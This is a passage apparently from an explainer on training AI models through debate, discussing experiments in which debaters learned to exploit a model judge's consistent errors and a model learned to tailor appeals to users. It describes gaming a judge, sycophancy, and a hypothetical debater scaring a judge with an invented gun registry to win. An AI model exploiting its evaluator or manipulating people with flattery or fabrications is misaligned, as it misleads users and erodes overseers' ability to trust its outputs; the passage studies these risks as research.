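In the worked model's terms, facing an opponent reduced how much the answerer gained from exploiting the judge, but not how much the critic gained. The two sides' gains did not cancel automatically, and the researchers had to adjust the rules to keep the critic from winning almost everything.

None of this is direct evidence about flattery, because the debaters in Kenton and colleagues' experiment faced the same judge model on every problem, and it had no stated identity or opinion to appeal to. Kenton and colleagues found that skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at solving them, probably because the judge makes the same kinds of mistake whatever the problem. A political preference could be just as easy to exploit if every judge shared it, but if judges differed, the model would have to learn which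 appeal suits which judge, as Williams and colleagues' model did with its users.

The maths problems also had correct answers. A critic that finds a real error can prove it to the judge with a calculation, which no debater can do on a question of values. Kenton and colleagues expect a model judge to have more trouble telling sycophantic arguments from sound ones on subjective questions, and they have not yet tested whether the benefits of debate extend to such questions.

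On such questions, it may not be right to train debaters to ignore the judge's values. *Empirical Progress on Debate* argues that debaters must understand a person's values to know which arguments are relevant to her, and that no single debater could serve everyone. But if the reward depends only on the verdict, a debater would get as much reward for frightening a conservative judge with an invented gun registry as for explaining what background checks would mean for lawful owners.
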